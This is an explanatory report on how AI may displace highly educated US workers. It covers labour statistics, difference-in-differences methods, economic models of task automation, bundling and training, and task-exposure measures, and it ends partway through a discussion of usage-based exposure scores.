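# AI and the Displacement of Highly Educated Workers: Who Is Affected First, Which Roles Last, and How Fast

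## What counts as displacement, and which workers are meant

Displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) is a fall in employers' demand for workers in an occupation because AI systems do tasks those workers used to do. Employers may lay workers off or hire fewer new ones. In earlier decades, computers mostly displaced clerks and assembly workers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, attention has moved to programmers, analysts, lawyers, doctors and others whose work requires long education. AI can already do many of their tasks, yet most of their jobs still exist. It is unclear how long that will last, and for whom. Most of the evidence so far comes from the United States.

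### Degree holders, licensed professionals and white-collar staff

"Highly educated workers" can mean at least three groups. The largest is white-collar, or cognitive, workers, who hold management, professional, sales and office jobs. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, management and professional occupations made up 43.6 percent of employment in 2025 and sales and office occupations 18.7 percent, or about 62 percent together. The second group is workers with a bachelor's degree or higher, who made up 44.5 percent of employed people in 2024 (Census Bureau, 2025). The smallest of the three is workers with a licence, meaning a government's permission to work in an occupation. They made up 21.6 percent of employed people in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*.

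These groups only partly overlap. About a quarter of people in professional occupations have no bachelor's degree, and neither do more than a third of those in management, business and finance. The official grouping counts sales jobs as white-collar, so it includes shop cashiers. Many graduates also work in jobs that don't require a degree, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York classes them as underemployed. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reported that, by the bank's count, 42.5 percent of graduates aged 22 to 27 were underemployed in the third quarter of 2026. Some of them wait tables, while others have office jobs and so are also white-collar.

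Licensing divides workers in yet another way. In 2025, 71.3 percent of healthcare practitioners and technicians had a licence, as did 59.8 percent of people in legal occupations, which include paralegals as well as lawyers. In computer and mathematical occupations the share was 6.4 percent, well below the 16.3 percent in construction and extraction. A licence reserves certain work for the people who hold it, so doctors and lawyers have a protection that few programmers have.

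The choice of group also changes its mix of ages and sexes. About 49 percent of workers aged 20 to 24 had white-collar jobs in 2025, compared with 66 percent of those aged 35 to 44. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Higher share of employed women than men held a bachelor's degree* (2026), 49.6 percent of employed women aged 25 and over had a degree in 2025, compared with 41.7 percent of men. Women are also far more likely than men to do office and administrative support work, much of which requires no degree. A finding about recent graduates therefore may not apply to white-collar workers, or vice versa.

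### Occupations as bundles of tasks

A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as summarising a court ruling. A job is the set of tasks that one employer pays one person to do. An occupation is a group of jobs with broadly similar tasks.

Junior lawyers are one example. In the US, lawyers usually train for seven years after high school and then take a bar examination. New lawyers usually start as associates, working in teams with more experienced colleagues. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers* lists the occupation's typical duties: advising and representing clients, communicating with everyone involved in a case, researching legal issues, interpreting laws and rulings, presenting facts on a client's behalf, and preparing and filing documents. *Occupation keyword search*, from the US government's occupational database O*NET, lists more specific tasks, including analysing the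 probable outcome of a case from precedent and conferring with colleagues who specialise in the legal issue at hand.

A law firm associate usually spends more time on research and first drafts than a senior partner, who spends more time on clients and negotiations. AI does research and first drafts well, so it might take over much of the associate's week but very little of the partner's. A figure for lawyers as a whole would not show this difference.

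AI can speed up an associate's work without displacing anyone. Suppose research and drafting fill 60 percent of an associate's hours and AI halves the time they take, freeing 30 percent of the week. Displacement occurs only if the firm then does the same work with fewer associates, rather than taking on more clients or checking its contracts more thoroughly than before.

### Earlier computers and the demand for graduates

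Graduates benefited from an earlier wave of office automation. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) argues that computers could perform routine tasks, meaning those that a machine can carry out by following explicit rules, such as record-keeping or repetitive assembly. Cheap computing made the remaining work more valuable, since a manager with timely market data or a lawyer with a searchable library gets more done. Graduates had the advantage in that work, so demand for them rose. The paper's model can explain 60 percent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name.

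The paper's examples of work that computers would strongly complement included legal writing and medical diagnosis. Nobody could write down complete rules for either, and the programs of the time needed rules. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learn patterns from enormous quantities of human text instead, which is how they reach analysis and writing. (Autor and his co-authors did leave room for this: they wrote that such tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation.)

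As of late 2026, AI systems can research a legal question, draft a contract, analyse a dataset, and write and test software. Many work as agents, programs that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision, and these often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their reliability still varies by task, and people often have to check the results.

### From capability to a smaller occupation

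News reports can confuse announced job cuts with jobs already lost. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reported that US employers shed 75,321 jobs in November 2026. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, the monthly tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, gave the same number as cuts that employers had announced. Announced cuts may take months to carry out, and the plans may change. The total was the highest for any November since 2022, but announced cuts over the first eleven months of the year were down 41 percent from 2025.

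Between an AI system that can do a task and an occupation with fewer people in it, several separate things have to happen.

The first stage is capability, which means that AI can do a task to a usable standard, at least in a test. Researchers often summarise capability across an occupation as "exposure", the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. An occupation can have high exposure even if no employer has changed anything.

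Firms then have to use AI for the task, either in place of a person (automation) or to help one (augmentation). SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 research review from an economic policy institute at Stanford University, cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20 percent of firms use AI and a household survey in which over 40 percent of workers do. Both figures can be right because large firms adopt AI more often and employ more people. Neither figure shows whether a given law firm uses AI to draft contracts, and most adopters use it in only one or two business functions or only occasionally.

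A firm that needs fewer hours of work may hire fewer people. This is easier than dismissing workers, and human resources executives cited in the SIEPR review see AI's effects more in avoided hiring and merged roles than in layoffs. But hiring also slows for reasons unrelated to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes the weak market for young graduates mainly to low hiring across the economy, with workers staying in their jobs. The institute doubts that AI is the cause because the slowdown extends to industries that employ few young graduates. This is a fair argument against AI as the main cause of the general slowdown, but it does not rule out an additional effect in particular occupations.

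Layoffs are more visible, but their causes are easier to misread. Employers attributed 28 percent of November's announced cuts to AI, or roughly 21,000 jobs in a country with about 163 million people in work. But an employer's stated reason is weak evidence of displacement. SIEPR notes that some companies appear to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment or to undo excessive pandemic hiring. In neither case has AI necessarily taken over the laid-off workers' tasks.

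Finally, the occupation may shrink, meaning that fewer people work in it across all employers. This can happen without layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 31,500 openings for lawyers a year between 2024 and 2034, and only around 3,600 of them come from growth. The rest come from lawyers retiring or changing occupation. If employers left all of those posts empty, the occupation, which had 864,800 jobs in 2024, would shrink by about 3 percent a year, and the people harmed would be law graduates who could not find work as lawyers.

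These events can happen out of order, and any of them may not happen at all. A company may lay people off before its AI works. An occupation may keep growing while its youngest applicants struggle to find work, if employers hire experienced people instead. In this report, displacement begins when AI lowers the demand for workers, so AI's capability and use are conditions for displacement but don't count as displacement themselves.

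The transition period is the time between AI becoming able to do much of an occupation's work and employment having adjusted to that. It is made up of separate delays, each with its own causes. Firms need money, legal clearance and a good deal of reorganisation before they can put a capable AI system to use. They invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, for example, but the measurable economic returns came only in the late 1990s, after further spending on software, retraining and new ways of organising work. Once firms are using AI, how quickly their workforce shrinks depends on how fast people leave. If law firms needed 30 percent fewer lawyers and relied on departures alone, they would have to hire nobody for roughly ten years. Layoffs would shorten that considerably. Predictions of mass job loss within a few years can be right only if all of these delays are short.

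The start of the period is hard to date because what counts as "much" of the work is a matter of judgement, and the end is hard to date because AI keeps improving while firms are still adapting to earlier versions. Employment might settle at a higher level than before if cheaper legal advice brought in enough new clients.

### Difference-in-differences and pre-trends

Employment rises and falls for many reasons, so a drop after AI arrives is weak evidence by itself that AI caused it. Economists commonly address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The following invented example shows the number of jobs held by young workers, in thousands, in a country where AI tools arrive in 2022.

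| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts (AI can do many of their tasks) | 106 | 100 | 90 |
| Nurses (AI can do few of their tasks) | 100 | 100 | 97 |

Between 2022 and 2025 the analysts lost 10,000 jobs and the nurses 3,000. If the nurses' loss reflects the general state of the economy, the analysts would have lost about 3,000 anyway. The remaining 7,000 is the difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect. This estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, which *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) defines as the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same trend, on average, if the event had never occurred.

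The 2019 column casts doubt on that. Analysts lost 6,000 jobs in the three years before the tools arrived, while nurses lost none. A gap that was opening before the event is called a pre-trend. If it had continued at the same pace, it would account for 6,000 of the 7,000 jobs, and AI for perhaps 1,000.

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in AI-exposed occupations started to fall after rates began to rise but before ChatGPT was released. This leaves some doubt about how much of the later fall in young workers' employment in those occupations is due to AI.

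Checking for pre-trends helps but isn't conclusive. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that two groups can move in parallel for years and still diverge afterwards for an unrelated reason, and that tests for a pre-trend often lack the statistical power to detect one. The number of earlier years also matters. *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* describes how, in 2018, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner re-examined the supposed effect of a television show. They found "effects" of similar size in periods before the show had aired, and adding two earlier years of data was enough to reject parallel pre-trends. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) bases a test on this comparison, ranking the gap after the event against the gaps that opened in earlier periods. In the invented example, 7,000 is much less striking when compared with the earlier 6,000.

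What counts as displacement also depends on the comparison group. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares recent graduates with older graduates, who have the same level of education but have mostly already found a first job, and with young people without degrees, who also have to find a first job but look for different work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise by a statistically significant amount relative to either group in the summer of 2026.

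Whatever the comparison group, the method measures only the difference between the groups, so it misses any effect of AI that they share. Suppose, leaving the pre-trend aside, that AI also caused 2,000 of the 3,000 job losses among nurses. The general economy would then explain only 1,000 of the analysts' losses and AI would explain 9,000, but the estimate would still be 7,000.

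## Theory: why a job can outlast the automation of its tasks

AI can take over half the tasks in an occupation without half the jobs disappearing. Economists have several explanations for this, and each depends on something that more capable AI could change. One is that customers buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. Another is that some tasks are hard to separate, so a person who does one has to do the others too. The explanations also differ on pay, which can fall while employment holds steady or rise while employment shrinks.

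### The task model and new tasks

Most of this work starts from the task model, in which producing something, such as an audit, takes many tasks. The firm gives each task either to people or to capital (equipment and software, including AI), whichever does it more cheaply. If AI can do a task but costs more than a person for the same result, the person keeps it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the task model for forecasting and applies this rule each time a task is done, so AI may review one contract while a lawyer reviews the next.

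*The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, explains how Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the task model to separate several effects of automation. The displacement effect occurs when capital takes over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect occurs because automation makes production cheaper, so customers may buy more and firms may need more people for the remaining tasks. Innovation also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, which raises demand for labour again.

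Suppose an audit consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI takes over three. Each audit now needs 30 percent less labour. If lower fees bring in 20 percent more audits, auditors' total hours come to 0.7 × 1.2, or 84 percent of the old level. If checking the AI's work becomes a new task that takes as much time as each old one, the figure is 0.8 × 1.2, or 96 percent. Demand grows this way only if the saving is large enough to lower fees noticeably. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it replaces people but is barely cheaper than employing them. This is the worst case for workers, since there is little extra demand to make up for the lost tasks.

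In this model, employment lasts over the long run only if new tasks keep appearing and people keep getting them. That was a fairly safe assumption with past technologies, because a machine built for one task usually couldn't do the next. But AI systems can learn a wide range of tasks, and a second system may be able to check an audit done by the first. New tasks may also arise in other occupations, which doesn't help an auditor who can't change occupations.

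### Cheaper services and the demand for them

The extra work a lower price brings in depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which unit sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each unit of a service, and the price halves too. Unit sales then grow by a factor of 2 to the power of the elasticity, and employment is multiplied by half that factor.

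| Elasticity | Sales, relative to before | Employment, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

The same AI system could therefore eliminate 29 percent of an occupation's jobs or add 41 percent. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers still want about ten in total, the firm fires nine workers. If customers want far more calculators at the lower price, it hires. Farming followed the first pattern because people can only eat so much. Agriculture employed 40 percent of the American workforce in 1900 and employs under 2 percent now, as the economist Luis Garicano notes in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*.

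The table can understate job losses because it assumes the price halves, which happens only if labour is the entire cost and the firm passes on all of the saving. Suppose labour is 60 percent of the cost of legal advice and AI is free. Halving the labour then lowers the price by 30 percent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow by only 71 percent, and employment falls by 15 percent. If the partners keep the saving as profit, price and sales stay the same and half of the jobs disappear.

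The elasticity of demand varies by service and can change within an occupation as prices fall. A company needs one statutory audit a year at any price, while a small business that now signs contracts without reading them might hire a lawyer if the fee were low enough. Once most such businesses have a lawyer, further price cuts bring in fewer new clients.

More capable AI could also eliminate the human work in each unit sold, and then high demand would no longer protect workers. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, employment keeps growing as AI improves, as long as each unit still needs some human work. For example, if AI cut the labour per unit to a tenth and the price fell in proportion, employment would more than triple. But if AI did all the work, employment would be zero however much customers bought.

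### O-ring automation

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of production, one bad component spoils the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to the tasks within a job. The model multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so a brilliant legal argument is worth little if the lawyer misses the filing deadline. When some tasks are automated, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

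In Imas's model, the quality of a task is proportional to the time a worker spends on it, while AI does each task at a fixed quality and a fixed cost. For example, a job might have four tasks, with output equal to the product of their qualities. A worker who spends a quarter of the week on each task reaches a quality of 1 on each. AI also reaches a quality of 1 on each.

| Tasks AI does | Quality of each human task | Output |
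|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | (no worker) | 1.00 |

In this example, the firm has good reason to keep the worker even though AI matches the overstretched worker at every task. With a whole week for the last task, the worker raises its quality to 4, and the firm would lose three-quarters of its output by dismissing them. In this way, the value of labour can rise until AI takes over the last task.

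Output can rise even if AI does its tasks less well than the worker did. If the worker's original quality is 1 and AI takes *k* of *n* tasks, output rises when AI's quality is above ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) to the power of (*n* − *k*)/*k*. For one task out of four, this threshold is about 0.42.

Firms may also adopt AI in jumps. Suppose a job has four tasks and AI costs 1.45 units of output per task. Automating one task adds only 1.37 units, so the firm loses money, but automating two adds 3 units at a cost of 2.9. A small fall in the price of AI, or a small rise in its quality, can then take a firm from automating none of the job to automating half of it.

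The number of tasks in a job matters too. Imas supposes that automating a task costs $10 million. The firm may not find this worthwhile if a person still has to do 19 other tasks, but if this is the last one, it can save the whole salary. Imas therefore considers long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, more at risk than management consultants, who combine seven or eight tasks that depend on each other. By the same reasoning, a consultant whose tasks are automated one by one eventually becomes as vulnerable as the truck driver. A reader commenting on the essay summarized its message to white-collar workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." *Automation, Partial and Full* uses a different production model and similarly finds that demand for human work rises while automation is partial and declines once it is complete.

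Jobs persist in the O-ring model because extra time improves the remaining tasks and AI can't match a person who concentrates on them. Either condition may not hold. Four hours of checking a contract is rarely four times as good as one hour, so the real gain from focus is probably smaller than in the table. And if AI reached a quality of 4 on the last task, the worker would add nothing. Pay may become less predictable even before that because, as Gans points out, a firm that could credibly automate the whole job has a better alternative to keeping its workers.

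The focus mechanism doesn't determine how many workers a firm needs, either. If each lawyer produces much more work but clients don't want much more, some lawyers will still lose their jobs.

### Tasks that are hard to separate

The O-ring model assumes that one worker does all the tasks that AI doesn't. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask when this is true. In their model a job has two tasks. AI can help a worker who does both, or it can do one task alone and leave the other to a person. In a weak bundle, the tasks can be split with little loss, so AI does one, the job narrows, and employment falls if demand for the product is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be split this way, so AI makes the worker better at the job but doesn't replace them. Garicano, Li and Wu also wrote a book on the subject, *Messy Jobs* (2026).

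According to Silicon Continent, tasks can stay bundled in one job because nobody can tell in advance which of them a customer will need. A call about a small billing error may turn out to concern a much harder problem, and handing it back and forth between AI and a person takes time. A leading customer service firm in Hangzhou had used a specialised AI model for two years and still needed human agents, partly because a manager there thought constant switching would cost too much.

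Other tasks belong together because doing one makes a person better at another. For example, a doctor who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. *Workflows and Automation* shows that people keep doing some tasks that AI could do, because doing them helps with tasks that it can't. Automating the first few tasks in such a group barely changes output, and automating the rest changes it much more.

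Responsibility can also be hard to divide. If AI drafts a document, a person signs it and something goes wrong, clients and regulators want to know whom to blame. Garicano extends this argument to managers, who decide matters that no contract covers and settle disputes between departments. Colleagues accept these decisions partly because they can hold the manager to account.

Accounting has both kinds of bundle. A 2013 study put the probability that accountants and auditors would be automated at 94 percent. Garicano points out that about 1.6 million of them still work in the US, and that official projections show the occupation growing by 5 percent by 2034, while bookkeeping and accounting clerks decline by 6 percent. Accountants apply tax law to a particular client and answer for the result, whereas clerks mostly record transactions and reconcile ledgers, work that is easy to separate from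 the rest. The projected contrast fits the theory, though these are projections rather than outcomes.

An occupation can survive in this way and still lose most of its workers. The number of travel agents has fallen by more than 60 percent from its peak around 2000, because customers could easily book flights without them. The remaining agents moved into luxury and custom trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025.

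Tasks stay bundled into one job only while splitting them up is expensive, and AI could make it cheaper. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk, Garicano sees this unbundling as the real threat to workers. If coordination costs fall, AI does more of the tasks and little of each job remains. More people can then do the remaining work, so pay for it collapses.

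One way this could happen is that AI does longer stretches of work without handing anything back. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI tends to carry out neighbouring steps in chains, and that it does less of a job when the steps suited to AI are scattered among steps that aren't. An agent that can work alone for a day can do many of the steps in between. The Hangzhou manager's objection to constant switching would then be weaker.

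Responsibility is a firmer barrier because it depends on courts and licensing bodies as well as on AI's abilities. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire the standing to hold authority, but the institutions that let human managers do so took centuries to build. But this barrier protects a role more than the number of people in it. One law firm partner can sign work drafted by AI instead of by five associates. Gans (2026) makes a related point in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, arguing that bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

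### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks are automated as well as how many. Their model ranks tasks by the expertise they require. A worker can do only tasks at or below their own level, and has to do every task in the occupation that machines don't. Entering the occupation therefore requires enough expertise to do the hardest remaining task.

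If automation removes a job's inexpert tasks, workers spend more of their time on the expert ones. They become more productive and their pay rises, but fewer people are qualified for the remaining work, so employment falls relative to other occupations. If automation removes the expert tasks, people with less training can enter, so employment rises and pay falls. Removing tasks therefore affects the supply of workers as well as the demand for them, while most other models include only demand.

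Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two US occupations that computers changed greatly between 1980 and 2018. Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping, so problem-solving made up more of their remaining work. Their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Stock and inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding tasks, such as checking prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting and stocking. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

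Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored the expertise of each task by its wording, assuming that descriptions of expert tasks use rarer and more specialised words. This measure is indirect, but it predicts which occupations pay more.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment of accounting clerks may instead have fallen simply because clerks became more productive and employers didn't need much more bookkeeping. Their model excludes this explanation because they assume a demand elasticity above one, which means higher productivity can't by itself reduce employment in an occupation.

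AI's effect on lawyers depends on which tasks it automates. If it automates document review and first drafts, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do may earn more. If it automates legal analysis and leaves routine contact with clients, people without a law degree could do the job, and pay would fall. Licensing rules can keep those people out, so lawyers' pay might hold up for a while even after the work no longer requires their training.

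Work never runs out in this model, because every occupation includes some generic tasks that need no expertise and that machines can't do. People whose expertise loses its value can always do these, at lower pay. If AI could also do the generic tasks, they would lose this fallback. The model also assumes that workers can't hand their supporting tasks to anyone else. One of the paper's examples is filing a claim for travel expenses, which is hard to delegate because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. An AI agent with access to the traveller's email and calendar could probably identify the expenses.

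### Standardised tasks and lower pay

Technology can also reduce pay even when people still do every task. *The Commoditization of Labor* (Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2026) studies technology that makes it matter less who does the work. For example, a good barista makes only slightly better coffee than a bad one when both use an espresso machine.

In their model, output is *z*ˢ × *ω*¹⁻ˢ, where *z* is the quality of the firm's technology, *ω* is how well the worker suits the job, and *s* is the share of tasks the firm has standardised. Suppose one applicant suits the job twice as well as another. The better applicant produces twice as much if no tasks are standardised, 41 percent more if half are, and 7 percent more if nine-tenths are.

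A firm in that last position can take almost any applicant, so it fills vacancies easily and loses little if a worker leaves. It can therefore pay less relative to what the worker produces. Kim (2026), in *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”*, summarises the paper's numbers for very large firms. As these firms raise the standardised share from 0.5 to 0.63, their output per worker grows by more than 25 percent, while their pay premium over small firms falls from 50 to 30 percent.

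The model was designed to explain service industries such as retail over recent decades, but AI might have a similar effect on office work. If AI gives every analyst a competent first draft, employers have less reason to pay extra for the best analyst.

Stable employment is partly an assumption of the basic model, which fixes the number of firms and jobs for simplicity, although Fukui and colleagues note that they could relax this. The result also depends on employers having some power over wages. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) use a different model, in which workers choose occupations and build up skills. They find that AI raises average wages and narrows wage inequality, mainly because tasks become simpler.

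In the commoditisation model, people stay employed because someone still has to carry out each standardised task. More capable AI could remove that need, because once a firm has written a procedure clearly enough for any worker to follow, AI may be able to follow it too. Falling pay could then be an early stage of displacement.

### Tacit knowledge and the training of juniors

AI can acquire codified knowledge, which people can write down in books, manuals and databases, more easily than tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words, such as a litigator's sense of when a judge is losing patience. Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) quotes Garicano's example of a head of engineering at a factory, who decides whom to hire and which machines to buy, then negotiates the plans with workers and superiors. Garicano argues that AI makes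 textbook knowledge easy to obtain, but that most of the value in such a job comes from knowing the particular factory and its people.

New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, so AI should replace juniors first. Researchers have tested this prediction with payroll records. Replacing juniors would also leave fewer experienced workers later, because juniors acquire tacit knowledge by working next to seniors.

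Firms are reluctant to pay for general training because a competitor can hire the worker afterward. The economist Gary Becker identified this problem, and the usual solution is for juniors to cover the cost of their training through their work. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. That revenue covers the cost of teaching the associate. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has much less to offer in return for training.

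Juniors can't easily pay money for their training. In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), they start with no wealth and can't borrow against what they will learn, because a lender can't repossess knowledge. Wages also can't go below zero. Juniors can therefore offer only their labour in exchange for training, and automation makes that labour less valuable.

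Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, work out when the exchange survives. In a later version of the paper, the answer depends on the ratio of a fully trained worker's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if this ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), but not if it is below. In the earlier version, which defines the ratio slightly differently, training gets shorter below the threshold because the senior has less knowledge left to sell, and further advances in AI could end apprenticeships.

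For example, suppose a trained lawyer produces $300 of work an hour and a novice has to produce $100 to outperform AI. The ratio of the two is 3, and training is safe. If AI improves until the novice has to produce $120, the ratio drops to 2.5. But if the same improvement also raises the trained lawyer's output to $360, the ratio stays at 3. Training is therefore most at risk from AI that replaces beginners without helping experts much.

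Ide finds that learning can suffer even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. When the best experts automate routine work, each of them needs fewer juniors, and the juniors they no longer take on have weaker mentors. Output rises at first, but the best methods spread more slowly, and later growth can be lower. Experts who spend less time supervising each project can also take on more projects and perhaps more juniors, which works against the harm to learning. Ide thinks that early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful effect better, but direct evidence on who works for whom is scarce.

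When a firm hires fewer junior staff, the resulting shortage of senior staff takes years to appear. Suppose a law firm hires 20 associates a year, and a quarter of them become senior lawyers eight years later. If it halves its intake in 2026, it still gets five new senior lawyers a year until 2034, and then only two or three. In the meantime, its costs are lower and its work looks as good as before. The firm may also expect to hire senior lawyers from competitors, which works only if the competitors keep training them.

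This argument assumes that firms will still need senior people in the 2030s and that only people can pass on what those seniors know. Neither assumption is certain. AI systems learn from examples, so they might pick up some of a partner's knowledge from drafts the partner has corrected. If AI acquires enough of the partner's judgement, the shortage of senior lawyers won't matter much to firms, but the senior lawyers will lose their protection too. AI might also teach juniors some of what they now learn from colleagues, which would ease the shortage without removing the need for people.

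### What each model predicts

The models lead to different expectations about employment, pay and other things that researchers could observe.

| Model | Employment in the occupation | Pay | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task model | Falls unless extra demand and new tasks make up for lost ones | Either direction | New duties in job advertisements |
| Demand | Rises if demand is elastic enough, otherwise falls | Either direction | Lower prices and higher sales |
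| O-ring | Depends on demand at first, then falls suddenly | Can rise, then falls | Better work on the remaining tasks |
| Weak bundle | Falls if demand is inelastic | Workers get a smaller share of revenue | Narrower jobs |
| Strong bundle | Has more protection | Workers keep their share of revenue | AI use without narrower jobs |
| Expertise, inexpert tasks removed | Falls | Rises | Higher entry requirements |
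| Expertise, expert tasks removed | Rises | Falls | New entrants with less training |
| Standardised tasks | Changes little | Falls relative to output | Less selective hiring, shorter training |
| Junior training | Juniors fall first, seniors years later | Rises for seniors if they become scarce | More graduates starting at weaker firms |

Researchers can't distinguish these models using employment figures alone. Steady employment with rising pay is consistent with both a strong bundle that may last for decades and an O-ring job that is two tasks away from full automation. Researchers would also need to know which tasks people still do and how close AI is to doing them.

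Average pay can mislead as well. A firm with ten juniors on $80,000 and ten seniors on $200,000 pays $140,000 on average. If it stops replacing juniors and five of them leave, the average rises to $160,000, although nobody has had a raise. In data for a whole occupation, this would look like the expertise model's prediction of fewer workers and higher pay. Researchers need to follow the same workers over time, or compare people with similar experience, to see whether pay has really gone up.

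## Measures of which occupations AI can reach

To test theories about automated tasks, researchers use exposure scores to estimate which tasks AI can do. A score of 0.6 refers to roughly 60 percent of the work, not a 60 percent chance of losing the job. Some scores are based on judgements of what AI could do, and others on records of what people use it for.

### Rating a list of tasks

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, which lists about 19,000 tasks across about 1,000 US occupations. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each task, with results good enough that the recipient wouldn't notice or care that AI was involved. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need additional software, such as a tool for retrieving documents, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's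 score is the average across its tasks, with those O*NET lists as core counting twice as much as supplementary ones.

These ratings are judgements, since nobody tested a model on all 19,000 tasks. One set came from the researchers and from annotators who had reviewed AI output for OpenAI, and another from an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The two sets matched on only 65.6 percent of tasks, though they agreed much better on whole occupations. The annotators knew language models well but not most of the occupations, and they often rated a general activity without knowing who did it. For example, "carrying out financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing cheques and an online merchant emailing order confirmations.

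By this score, about 19 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed. O*NET also sorts occupations into five levels by the education, experience and training they require. No workers at the lowest level were in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with about 35 percent at the fourth level and 26 percent at the fifth. Exposure therefore rises with education, but is somewhat lower at the fifth level, where occupations take longest to enter, than at the fourth.

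The weight of 0.5 for tasks that need extra software is a convention that strongly affects the results. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) calculated that 5.5 million US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 if these tasks count for nothing, 36.2 million if they count half, and 74.1 million if they count in full. Much of the software that was hypothetical in 2023 now exists, so a higher weight is easier to defend than it was then.

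### Adding records of use

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) accounts for actual use by combining the Eloundou ratings with data from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the Claude language models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes both the paper and the index. The data cover August and November 2025 and include conversations on the Claude.ai website and traffic through the API, the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

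The resulting measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if it has an Eloundou score of at least 0.5 and at least 100 work-related uses in the data. The task then gets a value between 0.5, if Claude only ever assists a person, and 1, if all of the use is automated. The occupation's score is the average of these values, weighted by the share of working time each task takes. (Claude estimated the time shares.)

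Here are both scores for an invented analyst with four core tasks.

| Task | Share of time | Eloundou score | Uses in the data | Automated share of use | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise published research | 25% | 1 | 2,000 | 40% | 0.7 |
| Forecast sales from company data | 35% | 0.5 | 500 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Write regulatory filings | 20% | 1 | 60 | 50% | 0 |
| Meet clients | 20% | 0 | 150 | 0% | 0 |

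The analyst's Eloundou score is 0.625, whether the tasks are weighted equally or by time. Observed exposure is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.35. The filings don't count toward this because there are too few uses. Client meetings don't count because the 2023 raters thought AI couldn't halve the time they take, even though some people use Claude for them.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a large gap between the two measures. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work, but observed exposure was 33 percent. Some tasks were missing from the usage data. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated the task of authorising drug refills and sending prescriptions to pharmacies as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it.

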